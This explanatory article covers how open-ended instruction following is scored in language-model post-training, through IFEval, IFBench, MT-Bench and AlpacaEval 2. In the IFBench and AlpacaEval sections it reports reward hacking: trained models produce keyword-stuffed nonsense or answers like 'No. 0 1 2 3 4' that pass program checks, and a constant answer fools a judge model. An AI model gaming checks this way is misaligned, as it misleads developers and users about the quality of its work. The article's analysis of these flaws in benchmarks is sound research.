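# Benchmarks for open-ended instruction following in language model post-training

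## How an open-ended answer becomes a score

Post-training turns a language model into an assistant that follows instructions. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. A pre-trained model has a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that researchers used to put several solved examples before a question so that such a model would continue the pattern. After post-training, the model can answer a plain request without examples.

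InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, was trained in two steps. First, it learned to imitate good answers that people had written to sample requests. Then people ranked several of its own answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and those predictions guided further training. For the largest version, the two steps together took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model underneath (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Yet the people who compared the results preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

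Developers report improvements of this kind as scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts (requests to the model) and a fixed way of grading the answers. Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions with an answer key, and they miss much of what post-training changes. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares how a pre-trained model and a post-trained descendant of it answered a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both answered, in effect, that it grows. The follow-up question was how this affects the user's daily life. The pre-trained model gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while the post-trained model wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. The two models would have received the same score if they had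 been graded only on the multiple-choice question.

The follow-up is an open-ended prompt, so it has many acceptable answers and can't be graded with an answer key. Comparing answers with a single reference answer doesn't help much either, because a good answer can differ from the reference in nearly every word. Researchers made this comparison for years with formulas that count shared words and phrases, but Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such formulas often track human preferences poorly.

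### One email, three grades

Suppose a user asks for an email declining an invitation to speak at a conference in May. The email must be under 100 words, must not contain the word "unfortunately", and must make clear that the user would be glad to be asked again next year. Two models each write a draft.

The short draft reads: "Thank you for inviting me to speak in May. I can't take part this time, but I would be delighted to hear from you about next year's conference. I hope the event goes well." The long draft is 130 words. It praises the programme, says that a family wedding falls in the same week (the user didn't mention a wedding), and ends with the hope that "our paths will cross again".

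A program can grade part of this by counting the words and searching for "unfortunately". The short draft passes both checks and the long draft passes one. The program is fast, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. But it has no good way to check the condition about next year. A search for the phrase "next year" would accept "I am busy next year as well" and reject "do keep me in mind for the 2028 conference". An email containing only the word "No" would also pass both checks. Grading by program therefore requires conditions that a program can verify, and it leaves the rest of the answer ungraded.

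For the rest, developers use a judge, which is a language model that grades answers. Papers also call it a grader or a verifier. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the request, both drafts, and an instruction to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. It then names the better draft or declares a tie. Most judges would presumably pick the short draft here, but one that favors detail might pick the other. The judge often writes a few sentences of explanation, but only its verdict enters the score.

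A single verdict is weak evidence, so developers repeat the comparison over hundreds of prompts, always against answers from the same baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's. If the judge prefers the new model on 270 of 500 prompts, the win rate is 54%. The same answers would have a higher win rate against a weaker baseline. The win rate also doesn't show how many answers followed a particular instruction, such as keeping an email under 100 words.

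The judge can also work through a list. A criterion is one statement about an answer that the judge marks as met or not met, and a rubric is the list of criteria for one prompt, often with a weight for each. (Usage varies a little: Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call each single statement a rubric.) A rubric for the email might look like this:

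| Criterion | Weight | Short draft | Long draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the invitation clearly | 5 | met | met |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 3 | met | not met |
| Makes clear that the user would be glad to be asked again next year | 3 | met | not met |
| Does not contain "unfortunately" | 2 | met | met |
| Does not invent a reason for declining | 2 | met | not met |

The usual score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a formula. The short draft gets 15 out of 15, or 100%, and the long draft gets 7 out of 15, or 47%.

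That 47% depends on how the verdicts are combined. If every criterion counts equally, the long draft scores 40%, because it meets two of five. The average of this share over all prompts is the criterion pass rate. A stricter measure is the task pass rate, the share of prompts on which an answer meets every criterion. The long draft counts as 0 on this measure. Since the same verdicts can yield 47, 40 or 0, two papers that both report a "rubric score" may be reporting different quantities.

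A presence criterion gives credit when the answer contains something, such as the wish to be asked again, while an absence criterion gives credit when the answer is free of an error or another unwanted feature, such as the invented wedding. Some rubrics instead state the fault as the criterion and subtract points when the judge finds it, which has much the same effect but makes the table harder to read.

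A rubric splits one large question ("which is better?") into several small ones, so anyone can see where an answer lost points. The score still depends on opinion. The judge has to decide whether "our paths will cross again" amounts to being glad of another invitation. The table above assumes it does not, but a lenient judge would raise the long draft's score from 47% to 67%. The choice of criteria is also a matter of opinion. This rubric has no criterion for warmth, so a curt, chilly email could score 100%.

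Developers first used rubrics to test models and now also use them in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, the judge's rubric score serves as the reward in post-training.

### MT-Bench and the first judges

Using one language model to grade another is a recent practice. Lambert traces it to the arrival of chat models, when test questions became open-ended. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2023, did the most to establish it.

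MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. For example, a model might have to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. The judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It graded each answer on its own from 1 to 10, without a rubric, and the model's score was the average of its 160 grades. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the post that introduced the benchmark, listed GPT-4 itself at 8.99, GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and LLaMA-13B, a model without post-training, at 2.61.

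To test whether GPT-4's grades could be trusted, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, then checked how often GPT-4 picked the same winner. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. "Over 80% agreement" became the standard defence of the method. The figure is accurate but somewhat overstates the judge's reliability. With ties included, agreement between GPT-4 and the humans was 66%, and among the humans 63%. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, rising from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. People checking whether a round of post-training helped are usually comparing models of similar strength, where the judge was least reliable.

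The same paper shows that training can teach a model to write answers that GPT-4 grades higher while teaching it very little else. Training a small LLaMA model on only about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%.

MT-Bench is now outdated. The best model already scored 8.99 out of 10 in the month the benchmark was published, which left little room for improvement, and Lambert assigns it to a "chat era" that ended in 2023. Language models are still used as judges, and they have known biases that readers of these scores should keep in mind. Position bias means that the judge favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, for instance because it comes first. Length bias, or verbosity bias, means that the judge favours the longer answer even when it is no clearer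 or more accurate. Self-preference, as most papers call a judge's bias towards its own style, means that the judge favours answers that it or a closely related model wrote.

These tendencies are specific to particular judges and change as the judges do. By October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that position hardly affected the newest language models used as judges, and that these models scored padded answers lower rather than higher. Self-preference has been more persistent. Pombal and colleagues still found it in rubric grading, even with criteria that leave no room for opinion.

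### Gains, points and intervals

A score is rarely of interest by itself, so papers on post-training report a gain. This is the difference in score between the trained model and a comparison model, usually the same model before that training. Papers state gains in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, rather than as a percentage of the starting score.

In one experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, training raised a model's rubric score on medical prompts from 25.1% to 35.5%. This is a gain of 10.4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 41%. If the model had started at 80%, the same 10.4-point gain would have been a relative increase of only 13%. A reported gain of "+4%" is therefore ambiguous on its own. From a starting score of 50%, it could mean a final score of 54% or 52%. For the small gains common in this field, the difference between the two readings can be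 most of the reported gain.

A score also depends partly on chance, because a different selection of similar prompts would have given a somewhat different score. Careful papers therefore report a confidence interval with the score. This is a range built by a method that covers the true value (the model's score over all prompts of the same kind) in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Pombal and colleagues build theirs by resampling. They draw items at random from their test data, allowing repeats, until they have a set as large as the original, and recompute the result. They do this 1,000 times and keep the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

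The win rate of 54% on 500 prompts (270 wins) has a 95% interval from just under 50% to just over 58%, or about two standard errors (the usual measure of chance variation) on either side. Two equally good models would each win half the time. Because the interval includes 50%, the result is compatible with a new model that is no better than the baseline.

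## IFEval: instructions that a program can check

A benchmark doesn't need a judge if it tests only conditions that a program can check. Google researchers built IFEval on this idea in November 2023. Short programs grade the answers to its 541 prompts.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of requirement, usually called constraints, that a program can check, which avoids the cost of human graders and the errors of judges. Some constraints limit the length of the answer, and others require or forbid particular words. Many concern form. For example, the answer must be in JSON (a format that other programs can read), have exactly N bullet points, use only lowercase letters, contain no commas, or end with a given phrase.

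Each prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints. One example in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version for the UK government's testing software, asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues added randomly chosen constraints to simple requests, used a language model to find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a model could do well just by recognising one stock wording.

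### Four accuracies from the same answers

IFEval has four scores, one for each combination of two ways to count and two ways to check. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answer meets every constraint, so it is a task pass rate. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. It resembles a criterion pass rate, except that a prompt with three constraints counts three times as much as a prompt with one.

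Strict checking uses the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so an answer can fail over a trivial difference. For example, if an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. Loose checking also tests the answer without the asterisks, without the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), without the last line, and with every combination of these edits. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

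Here is a small invented example with three prompts and five constraints:

| Request and constraints | What the model wrote | Met (strict) | Met (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list for a hike: exactly five bullet points, no commas | "Sure, here is your list:", then five bullet points without commas | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Poem about a cat: all lowercase | A poem in lowercase | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
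| Book review: at least 50 words, ending with "Worth every page." | 42 words, with the final phrase in bold | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Under strict checking, the model meets two of five constraints (40%) and fully satisfies one of three prompts (33%). Loose checking removes the first line of the packing list, which then passes the comma check, and the asterisks in the review, which then passes the ending check. The review is still too short, so the model meets four of five constraints (80%) and fully satisfies two of three prompts (67%).

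Loose checking can pass answers that break an instruction. For example, a 105-word answer breaks a 100-word limit, but it passes if its first line has ten words, because the program also checks the answer without that line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy.

The choice among the four measures also affects the scores of real models. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest measure (prompt-level strict) and 85.4% on the most lenient (instruction-level loose). PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1%. Papers don't agree on which number to call the IFEval score. *VerIF* (2025) reports prompt-level strict accuracy, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports them separately. If a paper reports an IFEval score of 85 without naming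 the measure, the model could be about eight points above the GPT-4 of 2023 or about equal to it.

### Exact grades for part of the answer

The main advantage of this format is that grading is repeatable, because two laboratories that use the same program can't disagree about an answer. Judges are much less dependable on difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,452 verdicts on which several strong models had repeatedly disagreed. GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, had a balanced accuracy of 56% on them, where guessing would give 50%. These cases were chosen to be hard, and GPT-4o reached 84% on an easier set, but a program that counts commas doesn't have hard cases of this kind.

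The disadvantage, as with the email declining an invitation, is that the program doesn't check the rest of the answer. One sample prompt in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer gives a name, a city and a year, but the program only counts the words, so any other name would also have passed.

Surge AI (2025), a company whose experts write rubrics for AI developers, made the same point with a more extreme prompt. The prompt asks for a research proposal on how language evolves, in at least 250 words, without commas or the letter "c". That rules out "communication", "change" and "syntactic". A rambling text about people talking differently and birds migrating would get full marks if it were long enough. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same company that presents its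 own rubric benchmark, also argues that IFEval was built around what is easy to check, at the expense of what it claims to measure.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in the alternative, but it is right about what the program checks. The score is misleading if a model gets it by writing about birds instead of answering the request. Between two models that usually address the request, a difference in IFEval score mostly reflects how well they keep to stated limits. These limits matter because software that expects JSON can't use an answer in any other format, and a user who asked for 100 words may have room for only 100. Other benchmarks can measure whether the proposal is any good, and a low score is easier to interpret when a test measures one thing.

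This defence weakens once developers train on the checks, because nonsense that passes then earns as much reward as a good answer. It also doesn't show that skill with artificial constraints carries over to the instructions people actually give. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Heiner based IFEval's relevance on the assumption that this skill does carry over.

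### IFBench and the fixed list

A developer can generate unlimited training examples from IFEval's 25 constraint types, so a high score may mean only that the model was trained on those 25. To test this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built IFBench, which they describe in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. IFBench keeps IFEval's grading method but uses 58 new constraint types. For example, an answer may have to contain at least ten palindromes, use two statements for every question, or avoid starting two consecutive words with the same letter. The team added most of these constraints to 300 unreleased user requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

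Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters, whereas GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, Ai2's own open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's list, learning those constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the team also deliberately chose hard constraints. Writing ten palindromes, for example, is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has practised neither. The team found better evidence by changing only the numbers in the constraints. A model trained on one range of values (say, limits of 20 to 40 sentences) and tested on another (1 to 20) scored consistently lower on IFEval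 than a model trained on the tested range.

*VerIF* provides evidence on the other side. It describes training on five broad kinds of constraint, with a program checking some and a judge checking the rest. Scores rose on most of IFEval's constraint types, including types not in the training data.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept IFEval's constraint types but wrote ten close variants of each prompt, changing details such as the wording or the word limit. A model got credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to about 78%, and the smallest Qwen3 model lost 62% of its original score. Much of this drop comes from the stricter rule. A model that passed each variant independently with a probability of 95.9% would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is lower than GPT-5's score. The changes in ranking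 are more informative. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th on IFEval but 7th on the variants.

### Training on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also used the programs for training. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a program checked whether each answer met the constraints, and training rewarded the answers that passed, which made such answers more likely. The constraints came from IFEval's list and from 29 additional types. The team started from a version of Tülu 3 that had already been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In a second run, they also used a model that predicts which answers people prefer to adjust the reward.

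| Benchmark | Before | Program checks only | Program checks and preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate against a fixed model) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that training on checkable constraints carries over to other checkable constraints. The gain probably overstates this transfer, because the training and test lists overlap slightly. Both include a constraint that a given keyword must appear at a specific position in a specific sentence, and both include a constraint that requires palindromes.

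But the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score, which depends on a judge's preferences, fell by 12 points. Pyatkin and colleagues print one extreme answer. The prompt was a maths problem about the price of flowers, with a minimum length and a list of words to include. The model repeated "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold and did not attempt the problem. Its answer was very similar to Surge AI's hypothetical nonsense answer. Adding the preference model restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score, but the gain on IFBench shrank to less than five points.

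Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in all five of their set-ups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, training on program checks raised IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Much of this loss was avoidable, though some loss is inevitable because a recipe that never repeats a word will be a worse recipe. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for answers that were plausible replies to the request alone, according to the original model, the quality rating was 4.6 and IFBench still rose to 34.6%.

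They also tested the assumption that Heiner questioned. They compared trained models with the originals on three benchmarks that use rubrics for more varied instructions. Training on program checks alone improved only 14 of 45 results, while training with the bonus improved 40. So if a developer trained on similar checks and reports nothing about answer quality, a gain on IFEval or IFBench is poor evidence that the model follows instructions better in general.

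Large commercial models have this problem too. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an IFBench request without its constraint, three judges gave its answer an average of 9.3 out of 10. With the added constraint that the answer must include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which got full credit from the program and a 2 from the judges.

### Scores in 2026

IFEval no longer separates the best models. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a leaderboard that draws largely on developers' own figures, had a top score of 96.8% in November 2026. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, was second with 96.7%, while K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, had 92.4%. With 541 prompts, a score of 96% has a 95% interval of nearly two points on either side, so the order at the top is unreliable. Many entries also don't record which of the four accuracies the developer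 used.

IFEval scores still vary widely among small models, but it isn't clear what the differences mean. In August 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* compared several models that process both images and text. The company's own model scored 82.3% on IFEval and InternVL 3.5 4B scored 35.4%, but on IFBench they scored 25.8% and 24.5%. Either Liquid AI's model had mainly learned IFEval's list of instructions, or IFBench is too hard to show the difference between models of this size.

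Large models still score very differently on IFBench. According to Ai2 (2026), in May the best Grok model scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was then near the top of a broad index of model ability. By late November the highest score was only slightly higher, at 83.3% for Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*. Grok 4.3's lead amounts to about one prompt, since the public test set has 294 prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*.

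The larger gaps are real, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better result for the user. Yoon and colleagues found that, among the leading models, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests. A model can score low because it can't follow an awkward constraint or because it prioritizes a useful answer over the constraint, and the program's check doesn't distinguish between these cases.

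## AlpacaEval 2: win rate against a fixed model

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares whole answers, including the parts that IFEval's programs don't grade. Tülu 3 lost 12 points on this benchmark after training on program checks. Researchers at Stanford built the first version in 2023 to track progress on their own small models, and many other groups adopted it.

AlpacaEval 2 scores a model by its win rate against the November 2023 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The first version of the benchmark used a weaker baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so its scores are much higher. Stanford's Alpaca 7B, for example, has a win rate of 26.5% on the first version and 2.6% on the second.

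### From 805 prompts to a win rate

The prompts come from *AlpacaFarm*, for which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a test set that resembled what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca. Privacy rules kept them from publishing the real requests, so they combined five public test sets into a mixture that ranked models much as the demo requests did. It has 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Typical prompts ask what caused the Great Depression, ask about toys for imaginative play, or request a rap version of a Martin Luther King speech. They are short, averaging about 165 characters according to the *alpaca eval* page in the manual for EvalScope, a testing toolkit.

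According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software shows the judge both answers to each prompt in random order, so that position bias evens out over many prompts. The new model's score for a prompt is the probability that the judge assigns to preferring its answer, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.8. Identical answers get 0.5. The win rate is the average score over all 805 prompts, written as a percentage.

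The win rate averages these probabilities, so it can be higher or lower than the share of prompts that a model wins. A model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts has a win rate of 50%, although the judge favoured its answer only once. If a model instead has 0.55 on every prompt, it wins all of them but has a win rate of 55%.

A full run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes, so a developer can do one after every training experiment. Human comparisons cost about $300 per thousand, according to the same documentation.

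The project also compared several judges with people, using about 650 prompts with four human votes each. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority 68% of the time, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others 66% of the time. But a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62% of the time. When the two answers clearly differed in length, people chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 Turbo judge chose it 65% of the time.

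So the judge's preference for longer answers was hardly stronger than people's. This preference became a problem once developers tried to raise their leaderboard scores, since it is much easier to make a model's answers longer than to make them better. People would presumably stop favoring padded answers at some point, but nobody had checked whether the judge would.

### Taking length out of the comparison

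Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimate this with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting probabilities. For each prompt, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the new model is:

P = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50%, positive numbers to more than 50%, and negative numbers to less than 50%.

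The first term, θ, stands for the quality of the model relative to the baseline, and it is the same for every prompt. The middle term stands for length. Here d is the number of characters by which the model's answer exceeds the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences across prompts, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. The function tanh levels off for large values, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. In the last term, γ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects the new model's chances. (The full formula also has parameters for the baseline, which drop out because the baseline never changes.)

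To get the length-controlled win rate, the software keeps the fitted values and sets d to zero for every prompt. Since tanh(0) is zero, the length term disappears:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × the average of logistic(θ + ψ · γ) over all prompts

Take an invented model with θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and ψ = 1, and suppose that s is 500 characters. On three prompts where it writes more than the baseline, the calculation looks like this:

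| Prompt | Extra characters (d) | Difficulty for the baseline (γ) | Length term | Predicted preference | Prediction with d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 68% | 50% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 61% | 38% |
| C | 250 | −0.5 | 0.46 | 37% | 27% |
| Average | | | | 55% | 38% |

With its long answers, the model seems slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, but the judge would prefer it only 38% of the time if both models' answers were the same length.

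The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping a model with the baseline turns a score of 38% into 62%. Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the answer lengths, and the other averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers. Both matched human rankings slightly less closely.

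The leaderboard's maintainers estimated the difficulty values once, from the results of more than 120 models. The software fits the other three numbers separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change other models' scores. The length correction therefore also varies by model, rather than being a fixed deduction per character. If the judge doesn't prefer a model's longer answers to its shorter ones, φ is close to zero and the correction barely lowers the model's score, even if its answers are long.

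### How much of the length effect remains

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues had several models answer the prompts normally, then when asked to be as concise as possible, and then when asked for as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each win rate changed between the concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed (change in points) | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed (change in points) |
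|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% (+41.4) | 41.9% to 51.6% (+9.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% (+10.9) | 23.0% to 23.2% (+0.2) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% (+13.8) | 21.6% to 33.8% (+12.2) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% (+15.2) | 18.2% to 30.3% (+12.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% (+5.4) | 15.8% to 22.0% (+6.2) |

Adding one sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate across a range of 41 points, but its length-controlled win rate across only about 10. Over all the models tested, length control reduced the spread relative to the average score from 25% to 10%.

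Measured in points, the improvement is smaller for the other models. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still varied by 12 points after the correction, compared with 14 before, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a very concise answer can leave out something useful. But asking Claude 2.1 for more detail than it normally gives raised its length-controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3% without any training, and a paper could easily report a gain of that size for a new training method. Answer lengths are therefore worth checking even when a paper reports the corrected score.

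Correcting for length can change which model ranks higher. In March 2024, a Mistral model that Snorkel AI trained on preference data had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%. The Mistral model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,140. With length control, the Mistral model's win rate was 30.0% and GPT-4's was 30.2%.

Human votes also support the correction, though less firmly than people often suggest. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. Both correlations are high partly because the models ranged from very weak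 to very strong. A developer can't use them to judge whether people would notice a two-point gain between two similar models.

Answers are often longer for a good reason. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* describes experiments in which length affected the verdicts because longer answers contained more information. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more to say, the regression will attribute some of that quality to length, and the corrected score will be too low. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses a similar correction for its human votes and warns of the same problem. Its example is a reasoning question, where spelling out each step may make an answer both longer and better.

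The regression can also overrate a model. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the bad results to the answers' short length and gave 25.9%. The team then added a penalty that keeps φ small, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. However, no ordinary developer would release a model that answers this way.

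### Longer answers in the Delta Learning study

One training experiment shows how hard it can be to explain a length-controlled score. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on pairs of better and worse answers. Two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the answers. In one run, the team always labelled the larger model's answer as better. In another, GPT-4o read both answers and chose the better one.

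The two sets of labels agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and the trained models scored similarly on most benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the score rose from 12.2% to 36.1% with the simple size rule and to 29.9% with GPT-4o's labels. That difference put the size rule ahead on the average of all 11 benchmarks, 63.4 to 62.9. Without AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o's labels are ahead, 66.2 to 66.1.

Geng and colleagues think the likely cause is that the length correction penalised the model trained on GPT-4o's labels for writing longer answers. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so these labels would teach a model to write more, and the model did write about 200 characters more per answer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

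The first half of this explanation is convincing, but the second half doesn't follow from the formula. Setting d to zero removes the credit that a model earned through length. If two models were equally good at equal length, they should have about the same length-controlled win rate, even if one writes more. A gap of six points therefore means either that the judge preferred the lower-scoring model's answers less after controlling for length, or that the regression removed too much. The raw win rates would help distinguish these explanations. If the model with longer answers also had the lower raw win rate, the judge preferred the other model despite a bias toward length, so the correction couldn't fully explain the gap.

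A developer who uses one judge to choose training data and another to grade the result may teach the model a habit that the benchmark discounts.

### What a useless answer can score

In 2024, researchers showed that a "model" giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a top win rate. The company Klu's glossary entry, *What is AlpacaEval?*, reports that such a model ranks first in the leaderboard's data. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the answers are useful or even relevant to the prompts. Readers should look at some of an unknown model's answers before drawing conclusions from its high rank.

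The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary training. The researchers set out to fool the judge, and their demonstration gives no evidence that a model trained on normal preference data drifts towards a constant answer. A model that did so would also fail tests with an answer key, whereas the better of the two models in the Delta Learning study gained 24 points on AlpacaEval 2 and seven each on IFEval and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In ordinary training, the more realistic worry is a mild distortion such as padding, which can inflate a score while the answers remain sensible.

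### A 2023 opponent in 2026

GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, but papers still use it as judge and baseline. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests HyPO, a new training method, with the November 2023 preview in both roles. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also relies mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and reports that its method improved the length-controlled win rate of two of four models. EvalScope uses the same judge by default and doesn't support length control, so its AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates.

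It makes sense to keep the old judge because a new score is directly comparable with published ones only if the judge and the baseline stay the same. Dubois and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. This judge offset, the change in score when a different judge grades the same answers, is larger than most gains from a new training method. The five models in the test ranked in the same order under all three judges, but the gaps between them varied. Mistral Large was ahead of the June 2023 GPT-4 by 2.5, 7.7 or 11.2 points, depending on the judge.

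The drawback of this continuity is that the comparison is now of little use for evaluating strong models. A leading model of 2026 should beat GPT-4 Turbo on nearly all of these short prompts, so the win rate can't show whether one such model is better than another. The judge is also much weaker than the models it would grade, so it may miss the errors that separate them.

Small models still have room to improve on this benchmark. In the main experiments by Yuan and colleagues, models with seven or eight billion parameters had length-controlled win rates from 11.6% to 49.5%. In a further test, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 55.7% after training with HyPO. Taken literally, this means that GPT-4 Turbo rated the small model's answers slightly above its own. The result does not show that the small model was as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, because the prompts are mostly simple. The documentation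 warns that they may not represent advanced uses and that judges may value style over factual accuracy. It also advises against using the score to decide whether to release a model.

The baseline remains useful as a common opponent for two newer models. The starting score matters because the underlying scale is logistic. Without the difficulty term, a five-point rise from 45% to 50% implies that the new model would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the old one, while the same rise from 5% to 10% implies about 68%.

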